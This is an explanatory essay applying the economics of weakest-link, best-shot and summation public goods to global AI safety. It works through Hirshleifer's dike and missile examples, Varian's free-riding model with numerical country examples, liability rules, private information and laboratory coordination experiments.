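# Which parts of global AI safety are weakest-link problems and which are best-shot

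## What are weakest-link and best-shot problems?

A shared task is a weakest-link problem if the smallest contribution determines the result for everyone, and a best-shot problem if the largest contribution does. When each farmer along a coast builds the sea wall in front of his own field, the lowest stretch determines how much water all of them can keep out. When several laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can have it as soon as one of them succeeds. Economists use the two terms to classify public goods, which people can benefit from without paying and which one person can use without leaving less for others.

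AI safety, meaning the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, includes weakest-link tasks, best-shot tasks, and tasks where contributions add up. The type of task affects practical decisions such as where to spend money. If the least careful developer sets the level of safety for everyone, giving more money to the most careful one improves it very little. Spreading the same money thinly over forty countries is a mistake when the level of safety depends on the best research team.

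Writing on AI mostly overlooks this distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, presents safety as one general problem of free-riding, or benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. Each actor gains when others invest in safety and would prefer to leave the investing to them. That describes some safety tasks well but doesn't fit the farmers, since a farmer who leaves the wall to his neighbours floods his own field along with theirs.

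### Public goods and their third property

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. The economist Scott Barrett uses the example of star-gazing in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's enjoyment of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's, and when someone reduces light pollution, everyone nearby sees more stars.

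*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) gives international examples of four types of goods. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are non-rival and non-excludable, so they are public goods. Ocean fish are rival but non-excludable (a common good), and a satellite network is excludable but non-rival (a club good). A cross-border oil reserve is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good.

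Neither property determines who has to act for the good to exist. That depends on a third property, the aggregation rule (also called the aggregation technology), which is how separate contributions combine into the level everyone gets. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, a set of slides for the United Nations, pairs five such rules with three kinds of good and gives an example of each pairing. His weakest-link examples include keeping a global network intact, which is a pure public good, and air-traffic control, which is a club good. So showing that the whole world benefits from AI safety does not establish which rule governs its supply.

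### The dike and the missile

For a long time economists assumed, almost without discussion, that contributions to a public good add up. Jack Hirshleifer of the University of California, Los Angeles, broke with that assumption in a paper of 1983. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n actors and X for the level of the good that all of them get. The traditional rule is summation:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

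Hirshleifer set the weakest-link rule and the best-shot rule beside it:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If three actors contribute 2, 4 and 9, the level is 15 under summation, 2 under weakest-link and 9 under best-shot.

Hirshleifer's example of the minimum is Anarchia, a low-lying island with no government. Each citizen decides how high a dike to build along his own piece of shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest one and floods the whole island. His example of the maximum is a ring of missile batteries firing at a single incoming nuclear missile. One hit saves everybody, so the outcome depends only on the best shot. He concluded that, compared with cases where everyone's efforts are added together, voluntary effort falls less far short of the ideal when the minimum counts and further short when the maximum counts. He thought this helped to explain why people behave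 so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival can depend on each person doing his part.

The island became the standard illustration, and other writers added more examples. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, repeats a list from earlier work: a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, a pretty village with one eyesore, and an orchestra with one bad player. But Brooks also found a flaw in the island example. A worried islander could build a wall around all of his own land, including the inland side, and his neighbours' low dikes would no longer matter to him.

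Brooks works this out for two people who split a square island down the middle, so that each has two side-lengths of coast. To protect his half without relying on the other, a resident must also wall the dividing line. He then walls three side-lengths instead of two, which makes each unit of height cost him 50% more. The other resident can use the inner wall for free and build only along his own coast. Together they wall five side-lengths, while a joint dike would need four. Cooperation still saves money, but the two can end up with different amounts of protection, which is impossible under the pure weakest-link rule.

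The objection applies to more than floods, because an outcome follows the weakest-link rule only if separate protection is impossible or too expensive. For AI, the question is whether a country can protect itself from the results of careless development abroad, and how much that would cost.

### Rules between the extremes

Few real cases are as pure as the island or the missile. In a short correction to his own paper, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula for the ground between summation and weakest-link. Rank the contributions from the smallest to the largest, attach a weight to each rank, and add:

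X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the rule is summation. If w₁ is 1 and all the others are 0, it is weakest-link. Weights that fall from the first rank to the last give a weaker-link rule, under which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still count. Hirshleifer's correction covers only these cases. Weights that rise from the first rank to the last give a better-shot rule, under which the largest contribution counts most but smaller ones still count. If the last weight is 1 and all the others are 0, the rule is best-shot.

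Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, get the whole range out of a single parameter, here called r:

X = (b₁x₁^r + b₂x₂^r + … + bₙxₙ^r)^(1/r)

The b's are fixed weights on the actors. With r = 1, the formula is a plain or weighted sum. Values below 1 give weaker-link rules and values above 1 give better-shot rules. As r goes towards minus or plus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum or the maximum, respectively. A little extra effort by actor i raises X by bᵢ(xᵢ/X)^(r−1) per unit of effort. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so extra effort adds more the less that actor was doing before, which is why these values give weaker-link rules.

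If the contributions are again 2, 4 and 9 and each b is one third, X is about 3.5 when r = −1. Raising the smallest contribution from 2 to 3 increases X to 4.3, while raising the largest from 9 to 10 adds less than 0.05. When r = 2, X is about 5.8, and raising the smallest contribution by 1 adds roughly 0.14, while raising the largest by 1 adds roughly 0.52.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, consider weaker-link and better-shot goods prevalent in dealings between countries. One of their weaker-link examples is dike building, which Hirshleifer had used as his example of a pure weakest-link good. The weaker-link label seems to fit real dikes, since a breach at one point usually does the most damage to the land just behind it.

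Two more rules come up often. Under a weighted sum, contributions add up, but a unit from one actor counts for more than a unit from another. Sandler's example is controlling an outbreak such as Ebola. These weights belong to particular countries, whereas Hirshleifer's belong to ranks. Under a threshold rule, contributions produce no benefit until they reach a set amount. Sandler's example is an early-warning system for tsunamis, which presumably can't warn anyone if it is only half built.

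### A test with two questions

A rough way to find the rule for any task is to ask how the shared result would change if only the worst contributor got worse, and if only the best contributor got better.

| Rule | If the worst contributor gets worse | If the best contributor gets better |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | The level falls by the same amount | The level rises by the same amount |
| Weighted sum | It falls according to that actor's weight | It rises according to that actor's weight |
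| Weakest-link | It falls by the full amount | Nothing changes |
| Weaker-link | It falls a good deal | It rises a little |
| Better-shot | It falls a little | It rises a good deal |
| Best-shot | Nothing changes | It rises by the full amount |
| Threshold | Nothing changes, unless the total slips below the set amount | Nothing changes, unless the total now reaches it |

The convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship, so it is delayed if that ship slows down but arrives no sooner if the fastest ship speeds up. Economists would call the slowest ship the pivotal actor because its contribution sets the level for all. If new engines make that ship faster than the second slowest, the second slowest becomes pivotal, and improving the first ship's engines further doesn't speed up the convoy.

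Brooks's islander suggests that we should answer the question about the worst contributor twice, the second time assuming the others have had time to respond. If they can easily protect themselves, a worst contributor who does even worse mainly hurts himself, and a task that looked like a weakest-link problem is partly a private matter.

### Harms that any one actor can cause

Much of the worry about AI concerns a harm that somebody might release. The public good is then safety from that harm, and it is a weakest-link good if everyone suffers the largest harm that any single actor releases. Let hᵢ be the harm that actor i releases, so that everyone suffers max(h₁, …, hₙ), and count each actor's contribution to safety as xᵢ = −hᵢ. The level of safety is then −max(h₁, …, hₙ), which equals the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ).

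Barrett treats two harms this way. If one country fails to guard against antibiotic resistance, resistant bacteria can develop there and spread everywhere. If terrorists release a pathogen in one country, all the others are vulnerable. He expects countries to respond by spending less on preventing such an attack and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, which serve the same purpose as the islander's inner wall.

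Attack and defence show that whether a problem is weakest-link or best-shot depends on whose success one is measuring. The economists Kovenock and Roberson quote the IRA's statement after it failed to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher: she would "have to be lucky every time", and the IRA only once. They suggest that, for the government, the set of possible targets forms a weakest-link network. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models both sides of such a contest, with defenders who are as strong as their weakest member and attackers who are as strong as their best. The label can also flip in the other direction. A cover-up among a hundred employees collapses when one of them talks, so exposure is a best-shot good for the public.

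The weakest-link rule is less strict when failures depend on chance. Suppose ten laboratories handle a dangerous agent. Nine each have a 1% chance of a leak per year, the tenth has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. Under a pure weakest-link rule, the chance of a year without leaks would be 80%, the same as for the tenth laboratory alone. It is actually 0.99⁹ × 0.8, or about 73%. Making the tenth laboratory perfect would raise it to 91%, while making one of the others perfect would raise it to only 74%. Every laboratory affects the result, but the worst has by far the largest effect, which makes this a weaker-link rule. In Cornes and Hartley's formula, a product like this corresponds to r close to zero. The common claim that AI safety is only as good as the least careful developer probably makes most sense in this looser form.

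### One task, several stages

A task can begin as a best-shot problem and end as a weakest-link problem, and polio is Barrett's clearest example. Research in the United States, funded by a private charity called the March of Dimes, produced Jonas Salk's vaccine and later Albert Sabin's. The knowledge of how to make them was a best-shot good because one country's effort was enough to produce it, and people now use both vaccines around the world. Eradicating polio with them is a weakest-link good because a single country where the virus still circulates can undo the work of all the others.

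A weakest-link campaign can also include best-shot stages. Health authorities abandoned the attempt to eradicate yellow fever after the discovery that monkeys in the border regions of Brazil carried the disease. One competent team could establish that fact for everyone, and no amount of diligence elsewhere could change it.

It therefore makes more sense to classify each stage separately than to ask which rule polio as a whole follows. This is even more true of AI safety, which is a much more loosely connected set of activities. Inventing a way to check an AI system is a different job from getting every developer to use it, and there is no reason to expect both to follow the same rule. If a single stage combines two rules, it should be described as a mixture.

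### Earlier applications to AI

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum brought a version of the distinction into the AI literature in 2021, in a review of research on collective action. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the review, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, says that AI problems differ in whether the goods involved are excludable or rival, and in whether they depend on one actor or on some combination of actors. De Neufville's own summary, also titled *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treats the second difference as a matter of degree.

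This is useful but coarse, because one actor can be decisive by being either the best or the worst. The two cases call for nearly opposite policies, supporting the leader in the first and helping the straggler catch up in the second. The review is mostly about another subject, races between developers.

Blomquist and colleagues came closer to Hirshleifer's scheme, though the classification takes up only three short paragraphs of their roughly forty-page report. Their "aggregate efforts" category contains the joint development of standards for assessing safety, which they compare with the regulation of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Their weakest-link category contains basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, because, they argue, unsafe development in any one location could create risks for all. Their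 best-shot category contains fundamental advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) and in robustness (reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions).

Blomquist and colleagues give no formula or test for assigning a task, and the two questions above cast doubt on some of their placements. Barrett counts cuts in ozone-depleting emissions as summation because it makes no difference where the cuts happen, but standards for AI look different. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules. A standard that developers can escape by moving protects people little better than the rules of the loosest jurisdiction able to host them, which makes standards closer to a weakest-link problem. The case for monitoring everywhere also needs qualifying, because a country with few chips and small models can endanger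 the world less than one that is home to a frontier developer, an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. For verification and robustness, best-shot fits the discovery of solutions but not their adoption, and the report does say that the solutions must be capable of reaching everyone.

Blomquist and colleagues examine more thoroughly whether AI safety is a public good, and they find that parts of it are not. Computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent are all rival and excludable; a researcher who spends the year at one laboratory is unavailable to others. The expertise and institutional capacity that good practice requires may also be rival, and excludable for a time. Intellectual property can delay access to a new technique, but they expect the knowledge to spread eventually because the field commonly shares preprints and open-source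 code. The hardest cases are safety tools that also make AI systems more capable, since states may want to keep those from their rivals.

The report holds that none of this stops safety from being a public good, and for most of the list that is right. Chips and salaries are inputs, and private inputs can produce a public good, just as a dike built from privately owned clay protects the whole island. Results that somebody can withhold are a more serious problem, especially under the best-shot rule, though the report does not draw this conclusion. The formula X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) assumes that everyone gets the best contributor's result. If the leading laboratory keeps its method secret, every other actor has to use the best published method, and the level of the good is no longer the same for all. This is less of a problem for weakest-link goods, because a country that guards its dangerous laboratories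 well cannot keep its neighbours from benefiting.

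## Who free-rides under each rule, and how much safety is lost?

An aggregation rule determines how separate efforts combine into one shared level of safety, but not how much effort each actor chooses to make. That depends on how much the actor values safety, how burdensome the effort is, and what the others are likely to do. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* combines the rule and these factors in one small model. Varian was writing about computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators, but the model suits any group that shares a risk, including countries worried about AI accidents.

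### Effort, cost and value

Actor i makes an effort xᵢ, at a cost of cᵢ per unit. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, depending on the rule. P(F) is the probability that the system works, which rises with F in smaller and smaller steps. If the system works, actor i receives a value vᵢ, so its expected payoff is

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

An actor on its own would add effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, which happens where vᵢP′(xᵢ) = cᵢ. Here P′ is the gain in probability per unit of extra effort. The effort level that solves this equation is the actor's stand-alone level, and it depends only on the ratio of value to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ.

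The numbers in this example are not Varian's. Suppose countries A, B and C share the risk of a serious AI accident, and safety is the probability that none happens, P = 1 − e^(−F). Without any effort an accident is certain, and each unit of F removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Effort costs 1 per unit in every country, and avoiding the accident is worth 8 to A, 4 to B and 2 to C. Since P′ = e^(−F), a country acting alone that values avoiding the accident at v would stop at the effort x where v·e^(−x) = 1. Its effort would be ln v and safety would be 1 − 1/v. A would choose an effort of 2.08, giving safety of 0.875, while B would choose 1.39, giving 0.75, and C would choose 0.69, giving 0.50.

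The three countries' efforts are a Nash equilibrium if no country gains by changing only its own effort. The benchmark is the optimum, the set of efforts that maximizes their combined payoff.

### When efforts add up

Under summation, A wants a total effort of 2.08, and B and C want less. If A supplies all of it, B and C already have more than they want, so they add nothing. At any lower total A would add more, so this is the only equilibrium. Safety is 0.875. The optimal total effort F solves 14·e^(−F) = 1, where 14 is the combined value of safety to all three countries. This gives F = 2.64 and safety of 0.93. A stops short of the optimum because it ignores the harm an accident would do to B and C.

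Varian notes that this complete free-riding results from the simple form of the payoff. If countries paid out of limited incomes, several of them might contribute. His model also shows that the country supplying all the effort may not be the one that can do so at the lowest cost. If C could supply effort at half A's price, its ratio of value to cost would be 4, still below A's 8, so A would continue to supply everything at twice the necessary cost.

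### When the smallest effort counts

Under the weakest-link rule, no country gains by doing more than the least active of the others, so each matches that country's effort, up to its own stand-alone level. C won't go beyond 0.69, so A and B stop there too, and safety is 0.50.

That is the best of many equilibria. Suppose each country makes an effort of 0.3. A country that did more on its own would bear a higher cost and get no extra safety. A country that did less would lower safety for everyone, and even C would lose more than it saved, because at that point a unit of common effort is worth about 1.48 to C and costs 1. No country gains by changing its effort alone, and the same is true of every common effort from 0, where the accident is certain, to 0.69. Cornes and Hartley prove that, with ordinary preferences, every common level up to the lowest stand-alone level is an equilibrium and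 that there are no others. All three countries prefer the highest of these levels, so Hirshleifer and Varian both expected people to settle on it, but laboratory tests give reason to doubt that they will.

The optimum solves 14·e^(−x) = 3, because raising the minimum by one unit takes one unit of effort from each of the three countries. Each country then contributes 1.54 units, and safety is 0.79. Safety is lower than at the optimum under summation only because weakest-link safety takes more effort to produce.

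The gap between 0.50 and 0.79 arises because C, the pivotal actor, stops where more effort is no longer worthwhile for C, without considering A and B. This is not free-riding, since all three countries make the same effort. If all three moved to the optimum, A's payoff would rise from 3.31 to 4.75 and B's from 1.31 to 1.60, while C's would fall from 0.31 to 0.03. A's gain is about five times C's loss, which is the basic case for subsidising C.

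### When the largest effort counts

Under the best-shot rule, A can again supply 2.08 while the others do nothing. Safety is then 0.875 and the optimum is 0.93, the same as under summation. Varian treats the two cases as equivalent in the workshop version of his paper, but they are not equivalent in equilibrium.

Suppose B supplies its stand-alone effort of 1.39, which gives safety of 0.75. Under summation, A would add another 0.69. Under best-shot, only the larger effort counts, so A cannot add to B's. To raise safety from 0.75 to 0.875, A would have to supply the full 2.08 units itself. That improvement is worth only 1 to A (an eighth of 8), so A supplies nothing. B keeps supplying its effort because safety would fall to zero if it stopped. B acting alone is therefore a second equilibrium.

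C acting alone is not an equilibrium. It would provide safety of 0.50, which is worth 4 to A, but A gets 4.92 by acting itself. Cornes and Hartley give a general test based on the level of safety at which each actor is indifferent between relying on somebody else and doing the job alone. In the example, these levels are 0.62 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.15 for C. An actor can be the sole provider if the safety it would provide is at least as high as everybody else's indifference level. A and B pass, but C fails because 0.50 is below A's level of 0.62. Each actor that passes has an equilibrium in which only it contributes.

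In a best-shot game, each country has a reason to wait for the other to do the work. A gets 6 if B does the work and 4.92 if A does it, while B gets 3.50 if A does it and 1.61 if B does it. If both wait, there is no safety, and if both go ahead, B's money is wasted. Talking is less likely to settle the matter than in a weakest-link game, because the countries disagree about which equilibrium is best, whereas in a weakest-link game they agree.

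### What inequality does

If all three countries value safety at 4, each has a stand-alone effort of 1.39. Under summation, and under best-shot with a single provider, safety is 0.75 against an optimum of 0.92. The best equilibrium under weakest-link also gives 0.75, but that is the optimum under this rule, because the countries' combined value of 12 and combined cost of 3 per unit have the same 4-to-1 ratio that each country faces alone.

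| Rule | Values 8, 4 and 2: equilibrium | Values 8, 4 and 2: optimum | Values 4, 4 and 4: equilibrium | Values 4, 4 and 4: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 0.875 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Weakest-link | anything from 0 to 0.50 | 0.79 | anything from 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best-shot | 0.875 or 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The two cases differ in total value as well as equality, so dividing the same total of 14 evenly gives a cleaner comparison. The best weakest-link equilibrium then rises from 0.50 to 0.79, and the loss disappears. Best-shot safety falls from 0.875 with A as provider to 0.79, because no country cares as much as A did. Inequality can therefore greatly reduce safety in a weakest-link task, where free-riding does little harm, but can increase it in a best-shot task when one actor has an unusually large stake.

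An example from Cornes and Hartley shows how far the second effect can go. Two people each have an income of 8, and each one's payoff is private spending multiplied by the level of a best-shot good. In one equilibrium, the first person spends 4 on the good and gets a payoff of 16, while the second free-rides and gets 32. If the first person instead gives 4 units of income to the second, the second becomes the only possible provider and spends 6 on the good. The gift makes incomes less equal but raises both payoffs, to 24 for the first person and 36 for the second.

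### How sturdy are the results?

The good result for identical countries depends on the weakest-link rule being exact. Cornes and Hartley also study weaker-link rules that approach the minimum. Under these rules, identical actors have a single equilibrium. As the rules approach the minimum, that equilibrium approaches an outcome worse than the best weakest-link equilibrium, and this outcome gets worse as the number of actors grows.

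Their formula, with a weight of one third on each country, shows why. When all three efforts are equal, a country that cuts its effort by a small amount saves the full cost of that effort but lowers the shared level by only a third as much, so each country has a reason to cut. If each values safety at 4, they stop cutting where 4·e^(−X)/3 = 1, which gives safety of 0.25. The optimum is still 0.75. Under the exact minimum, the same cut would lower the shared level by the full amount, so no country would have a reason to make it.

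Some free-riding therefore returns in AI safety wherever the second-worst developer's care also affects the risk. But the figure of 0.25 is probably too pessimistic for rules very close to the minimum. Under those rules, a country at the optimum gains very little by cutting back, and it might stay there if it ignores such small gains.

The best-shot results are more robust. Cornes and Hartley show that, for one common type of preference, a better-shot rule that gives enough weight to the largest contribution has the same equilibria as the pure best-shot game, apart from ties. Smaller contributions would still add some safety, but too little for anyone to choose to make them.

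### More actors

If all actors are identical, adding more of them changes neither the best equilibrium nor the optimum under the weakest-link rule. Under the summation rule, the equilibrium also stays the same, but the optimum rises because more actors benefit. With ten countries that each value safety at 4, the summation optimum is 0.975 and the equilibrium is still 0.75.

The results change when actors differ. Varian supposes that they value the system equally but have different costs, as if drawn at random from one pool. In a larger group, the lowest cost is likely to be lower and the highest cost higher. Adding actors therefore makes the system more reliable under summation, where the actor with the lowest cost sets the level, and less reliable under weakest-link, where the actor with the highest cost sets it. Differences in how much actors value safety have the same effect. If a fourth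 country that values safety at only 1.25 joins A, B and C, the best weakest-link equilibrium drops from 0.50 to 0.20, while A can still provide 0.875 under summation. For a weakest-link safety task, then, the danger of having more AI developers is mostly that one of them is more likely to care very little about safety.

Having more potential providers can also make a best-shot task less likely to get done, since each may leave it to the others. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that a system with more backup can be less reliable for this reason. Suppose identical countries value safety at 4, and each can either do nothing or carry out a project that costs 1.39 and gives safety of 0.75. If they cannot agree on who acts, and each acts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and doing nothing, the chance that nobody acts is 21% with two countries,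 31% with three and 42% with ten.

### Acting in turn

The results so far assume that all actors choose at the same time. If one actor commits first and the others can see its choice, the results change in opposite directions under the weakest-link and best-shot rules.

If A goes first under summation or best-shot, and C is left out, A can do nothing, knowing that B will then supply 1.39 in its own interest. A's payoff is then 6, compared with 4.92 if it did the work, and safety is 0.75. If B goes first, B does nothing and A supplies 2.08, which raises safety to 0.875. In Varian's two-actor model of summation, moving in turn never gives more reliability than moving together and sometimes gives less, because the actor who cares most may be able to commit to doing nothing. He advises making the actor with the lower ratio of value to cost go first. Applied to AI, this suggests that a leading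 country that publicly rules out funding a piece of safety research may leave it to a country that will do less of it.

Under the weakest-link rule, acting in turn helps. The first actor knows that the others will match its effort up to their own stand-alone levels, so it has no reason to settle for a poor equilibrium or to exceed what the least interested actor will match. The only outcome is the best of the equilibria possible when everyone acts at once, which for A, B and C gives safety of 0.50. Visible early commitments can prevent a collapse to zero, but they do not narrow the gap between 0.50 and 0.79.

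### Liability and standards of care

A government could also make actors pay for the harm they cause to others. Under strict liability, an actor pays after an accident even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than a set level of due care.

Strict liability works under summation. If A must pay B and C for their losses, an accident costs A 14 instead of 8, so it chooses the optimal effort of 2.64. B and C are fully compensated and have no reason to make any effort, but the optimum under summation requires none from them. In general, the liable actor should be the one that can reduce the risk most cheaply. Varian cautions that overly generous payments could make people want to be injured.

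Under the weakest-link rule, the same compensation would reduce safety to its zero-effort level, because B and C would again make no effort and the smallest effort determines safety. Varian concludes that a weakest-link system generally needs a negligence rule, with the standard of care set at the optimal effort.

In the example, the standard is 1.54 for each country. If all three countries meet it, C's payoff is 0.03. If A and B meet it but C drops to its preferred 0.69, the chance of an accident is even, and C would owe A and B 12 if one happened. C's expected payoff is then −5.69, so it complies. C would comply even if it could never pay the full 12, as long as it stood to lose more than about 0.64, because it can gain only a little by shirking. This is encouraging for AI, where a large accident could easily cost more than a developer owns.

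Other equilibria remain, but the legal standard gives everyone the same level of effort to aim for. Varian notes that a negligence rule can also work under the other aggregation rules, though a uniform standard would be wasteful under best-shot because only one actor's effort is useful. The rule also depends on a court that can measure effort and collect damages. Developers within one country may face such a court, but countries mostly do not.

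### Private benefits

Safety work often brings the contributor a private benefit as well as a public one, and economists call the two joint products. For example, a developer that guards its AI model against theft also protects its trade secrets. In the economic model, a private benefit of 0.5 per unit of effort works like a cut in the unit cost of effort from 1 to 0.5, and its effect depends on who receives it.

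Under weakest-link, a private benefit for A changes nothing because A was never the one limiting safety. A private benefit for C raises its stand-alone effort to 1.39 and the best equilibrium from 0.50 to 0.75. Under best-shot, the benefit for A is the one that helps. A would then provide safety of 0.94 and get a payoff of 6.11, just above the 6 it gets by relying on B. This removes the equilibrium in which A relies on B, so the question of who goes first no longer arises.

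A private benefit that covers only part of the cost of effort does not rule out the worst weakest-link outcome, in which nobody does anything. That outcome stops being an equilibrium only if the first units of effort are profitable even when nobody else makes any. For example, if customers' demands made the first 0.3 units profitable for each country's developers regardless of what anyone else did, common effort could not fall below 0.3. Under the best-shot rule, private benefits can also do harm by giving whoever makes a discovery a reason to keep it secret.

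### Private information

All these results assume that everyone knows what effort costs everyone else. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) drops this assumption. In its example, two countries try to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them wherever the guard is weakest. Each country knows its own costs but can only guess at the other's.

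Under a weakest-link rule, when countries don't know each other's costs, extra effort is useful only if the other country does at least as much, so each country holds back. For a country with cost c, let H(c) be the probability that no other country has a higher cost. In the best equilibrium, wherever effort varies with cost, a country behaves as if its cost were c/H(c). In one of the draft's examples, with two countries, costs lie between 0 and 1, a country with cost c would ideally like a level of 1 − c, and the chance that a cost is at most c is √c. A country with a cost of 0.25 therefore has a 50% chance that the other's cost is no higher. It acts as if its own cost were 0.5 and contributes 0.5, although it would like a level of 0.75. The average level of the good is one third, compared with one half under full information. With three countries, the same formula gives no contributions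 at all, compared with an average level of 0.4 under full information.

Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, find that when actors have private information about their costs, lowering just one actor's costs benefits everybody, but making actors more alike can leave them worse off. A wide spread of costs can include many very low ones, which makes an actor with a low cost more confident that others will match its contribution.

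Countries can avoid this loss of safety by honestly announcing their exact costs before they act, then all contributing what the country with the highest cost wants. No country gains by lying, because exaggerating its cost can only push the level below what it wants, and understating it can only push the level above. But Barbieri and Malueg find that talk can be useless when the messages are too crude. In the 2011 draft's example, countries can report only whether their costs are likely to be low or high, and each wants to say "low" because that persuades the other to do more. A general declaration that a country takes AI safety seriously has the same weakness. Other countries could learn more from detailed figures on what its safety measures cost.

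## Do people and countries behave as the theory predicts?

In theory, countries that share a weakest-link task should easily settle on the best equilibrium, because they all prefer it. Economists have tested this in the laboratory since the 1980s, mostly with students who play for small sums and are often not allowed to talk to one another.

### Two players

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran games under all three rules. In the sequential version, one player chose a contribution and the other saw it before choosing. The results strongly supported the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. In the sealed-bid version, players chose at the same time, and their choices moved only partway towards the theoretical ideal.

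The economist David Levine describes an experiment with a best-shot game in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*. Each of two players could contribute one of five amounts, from nothing to $6.50, and both benefited from the larger contribution. A contribution of $3.28 gave each of them $3.70, so if one player contributed nothing, the other did best by paying $3.28, for a profit of $0.42. The first player could therefore leave the second to pay and earn $3.70, which is more or less what happened.

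In 1992 Prasnikar and Roth repeated the game with the same people moving first in all ten rounds. When players knew that their partners faced the same payoffs, the first movers contributed nothing in the last eight rounds. When players knew only their own payoffs, usually one player still paid $3.28 and the other nothing, but the payer was the first mover more than half the time. As Levine points out, first movers who pay never find out that their partners would have paid instead. A government that is unsure how much others value a piece of safety research may likewise fund it when it could have waited for them to do so.

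### Why large groups collapse

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tried the weakest-link rule on groups of 14 to 16 people. In each round everyone privately chose an effort from 1 to 7, and the experimenters then announced the lowest choice. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the pay in dollars for each round:

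0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level from 1 to 7 is a Nash equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone earns more at the higher levels.

In the first round, 31% of the players chose an effort of 7 and only 2% chose 1. After the third round, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. Fixed pairs did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7. When partners changed every round, efforts showed little or no trend.

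Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the fifth-round results of several experiments of this kind.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters because each extra member might choose a low effort. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 1 pays $0.70 for sure, while choosing 7 pays either $1.30 or $0.10. Choosing 7 therefore pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, the player has to be just over 50% sure of one partner, but in a group of 16 whose members choose independently, the player has to be more than 95% sure of each of the others. A player who is 90%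 sure of each has only a 21% chance that all fifteen choose 7.

This explains the caution at the start, but not why effort kept falling. In Crawford's model, players move part of the way from their own last choice towards the last announced minimum, with some random variation. The lowest of fifteen slightly different choices is usually well below the average, so it pulls choices down in the next round. The variation shrinks as people learn what to expect, but by then the group has reached the bottom. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, add that playing safe can be rational when players know that others sometimes make mistakes. In their model of the game, players choose 1 more than 99% of the time even at very low levels of rationality.

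The theory was right that weakest-link tasks give people little reason to free-ride, but large groups can lose most of the benefit anyway. Most players who drop to the lowest effort level are probably protecting themselves from a loss they expect someone else to cause. AI developers could be doing the same. From outside, a developer that skimps on safety because it distrusts its rivals looks much like one that doesn't care. Reassurance might be enough to get the distrustful developer to cooperate, while the indifferent one would need a payment or a penalty.

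A more forgiving rule may help. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also ran games with groups of nine in which the median effort determined the payoffs, and each group stayed at its first-round median. But Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why*, a survey of such experiments, warn against comparing these games directly with weakest-link ones, because the median game also penalized straying from the group much more harshly. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a weaker-link safety task would hold up better than a pure weakest-link one.

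### What restores coordination

The simplest remedy is to reduce the charge for effort. When van Huyck and colleagues stopped charging for effort above the group's minimum, people quickly moved to 7. When the charge came back, effort collapsed again, which suggests that a temporary subsidy for safety work might not create a lasting habit. Larger rewards for high common effort also help, but Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) note in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* that such rewards improved results in groups of four without achieving full efficiency. Communication and leadership worked well in very small groups and had mixed results in somewhat larger ones.

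Weber tried growing a large group from a small one. Two students began playing, and others joined at announced times until there were twelve. In some sessions the newcomers had seen all the earlier results, while in others they had waited in another room. Groups that started with twelve people or added uninformed newcomers never settled above the lowest effort. Several groups with informed newcomers did, some of them at 7, the highest level. By this logic, a safety agreement among AI developers would do better to begin with two or three that already trust one another, and to show later entrants a record of what those members did.

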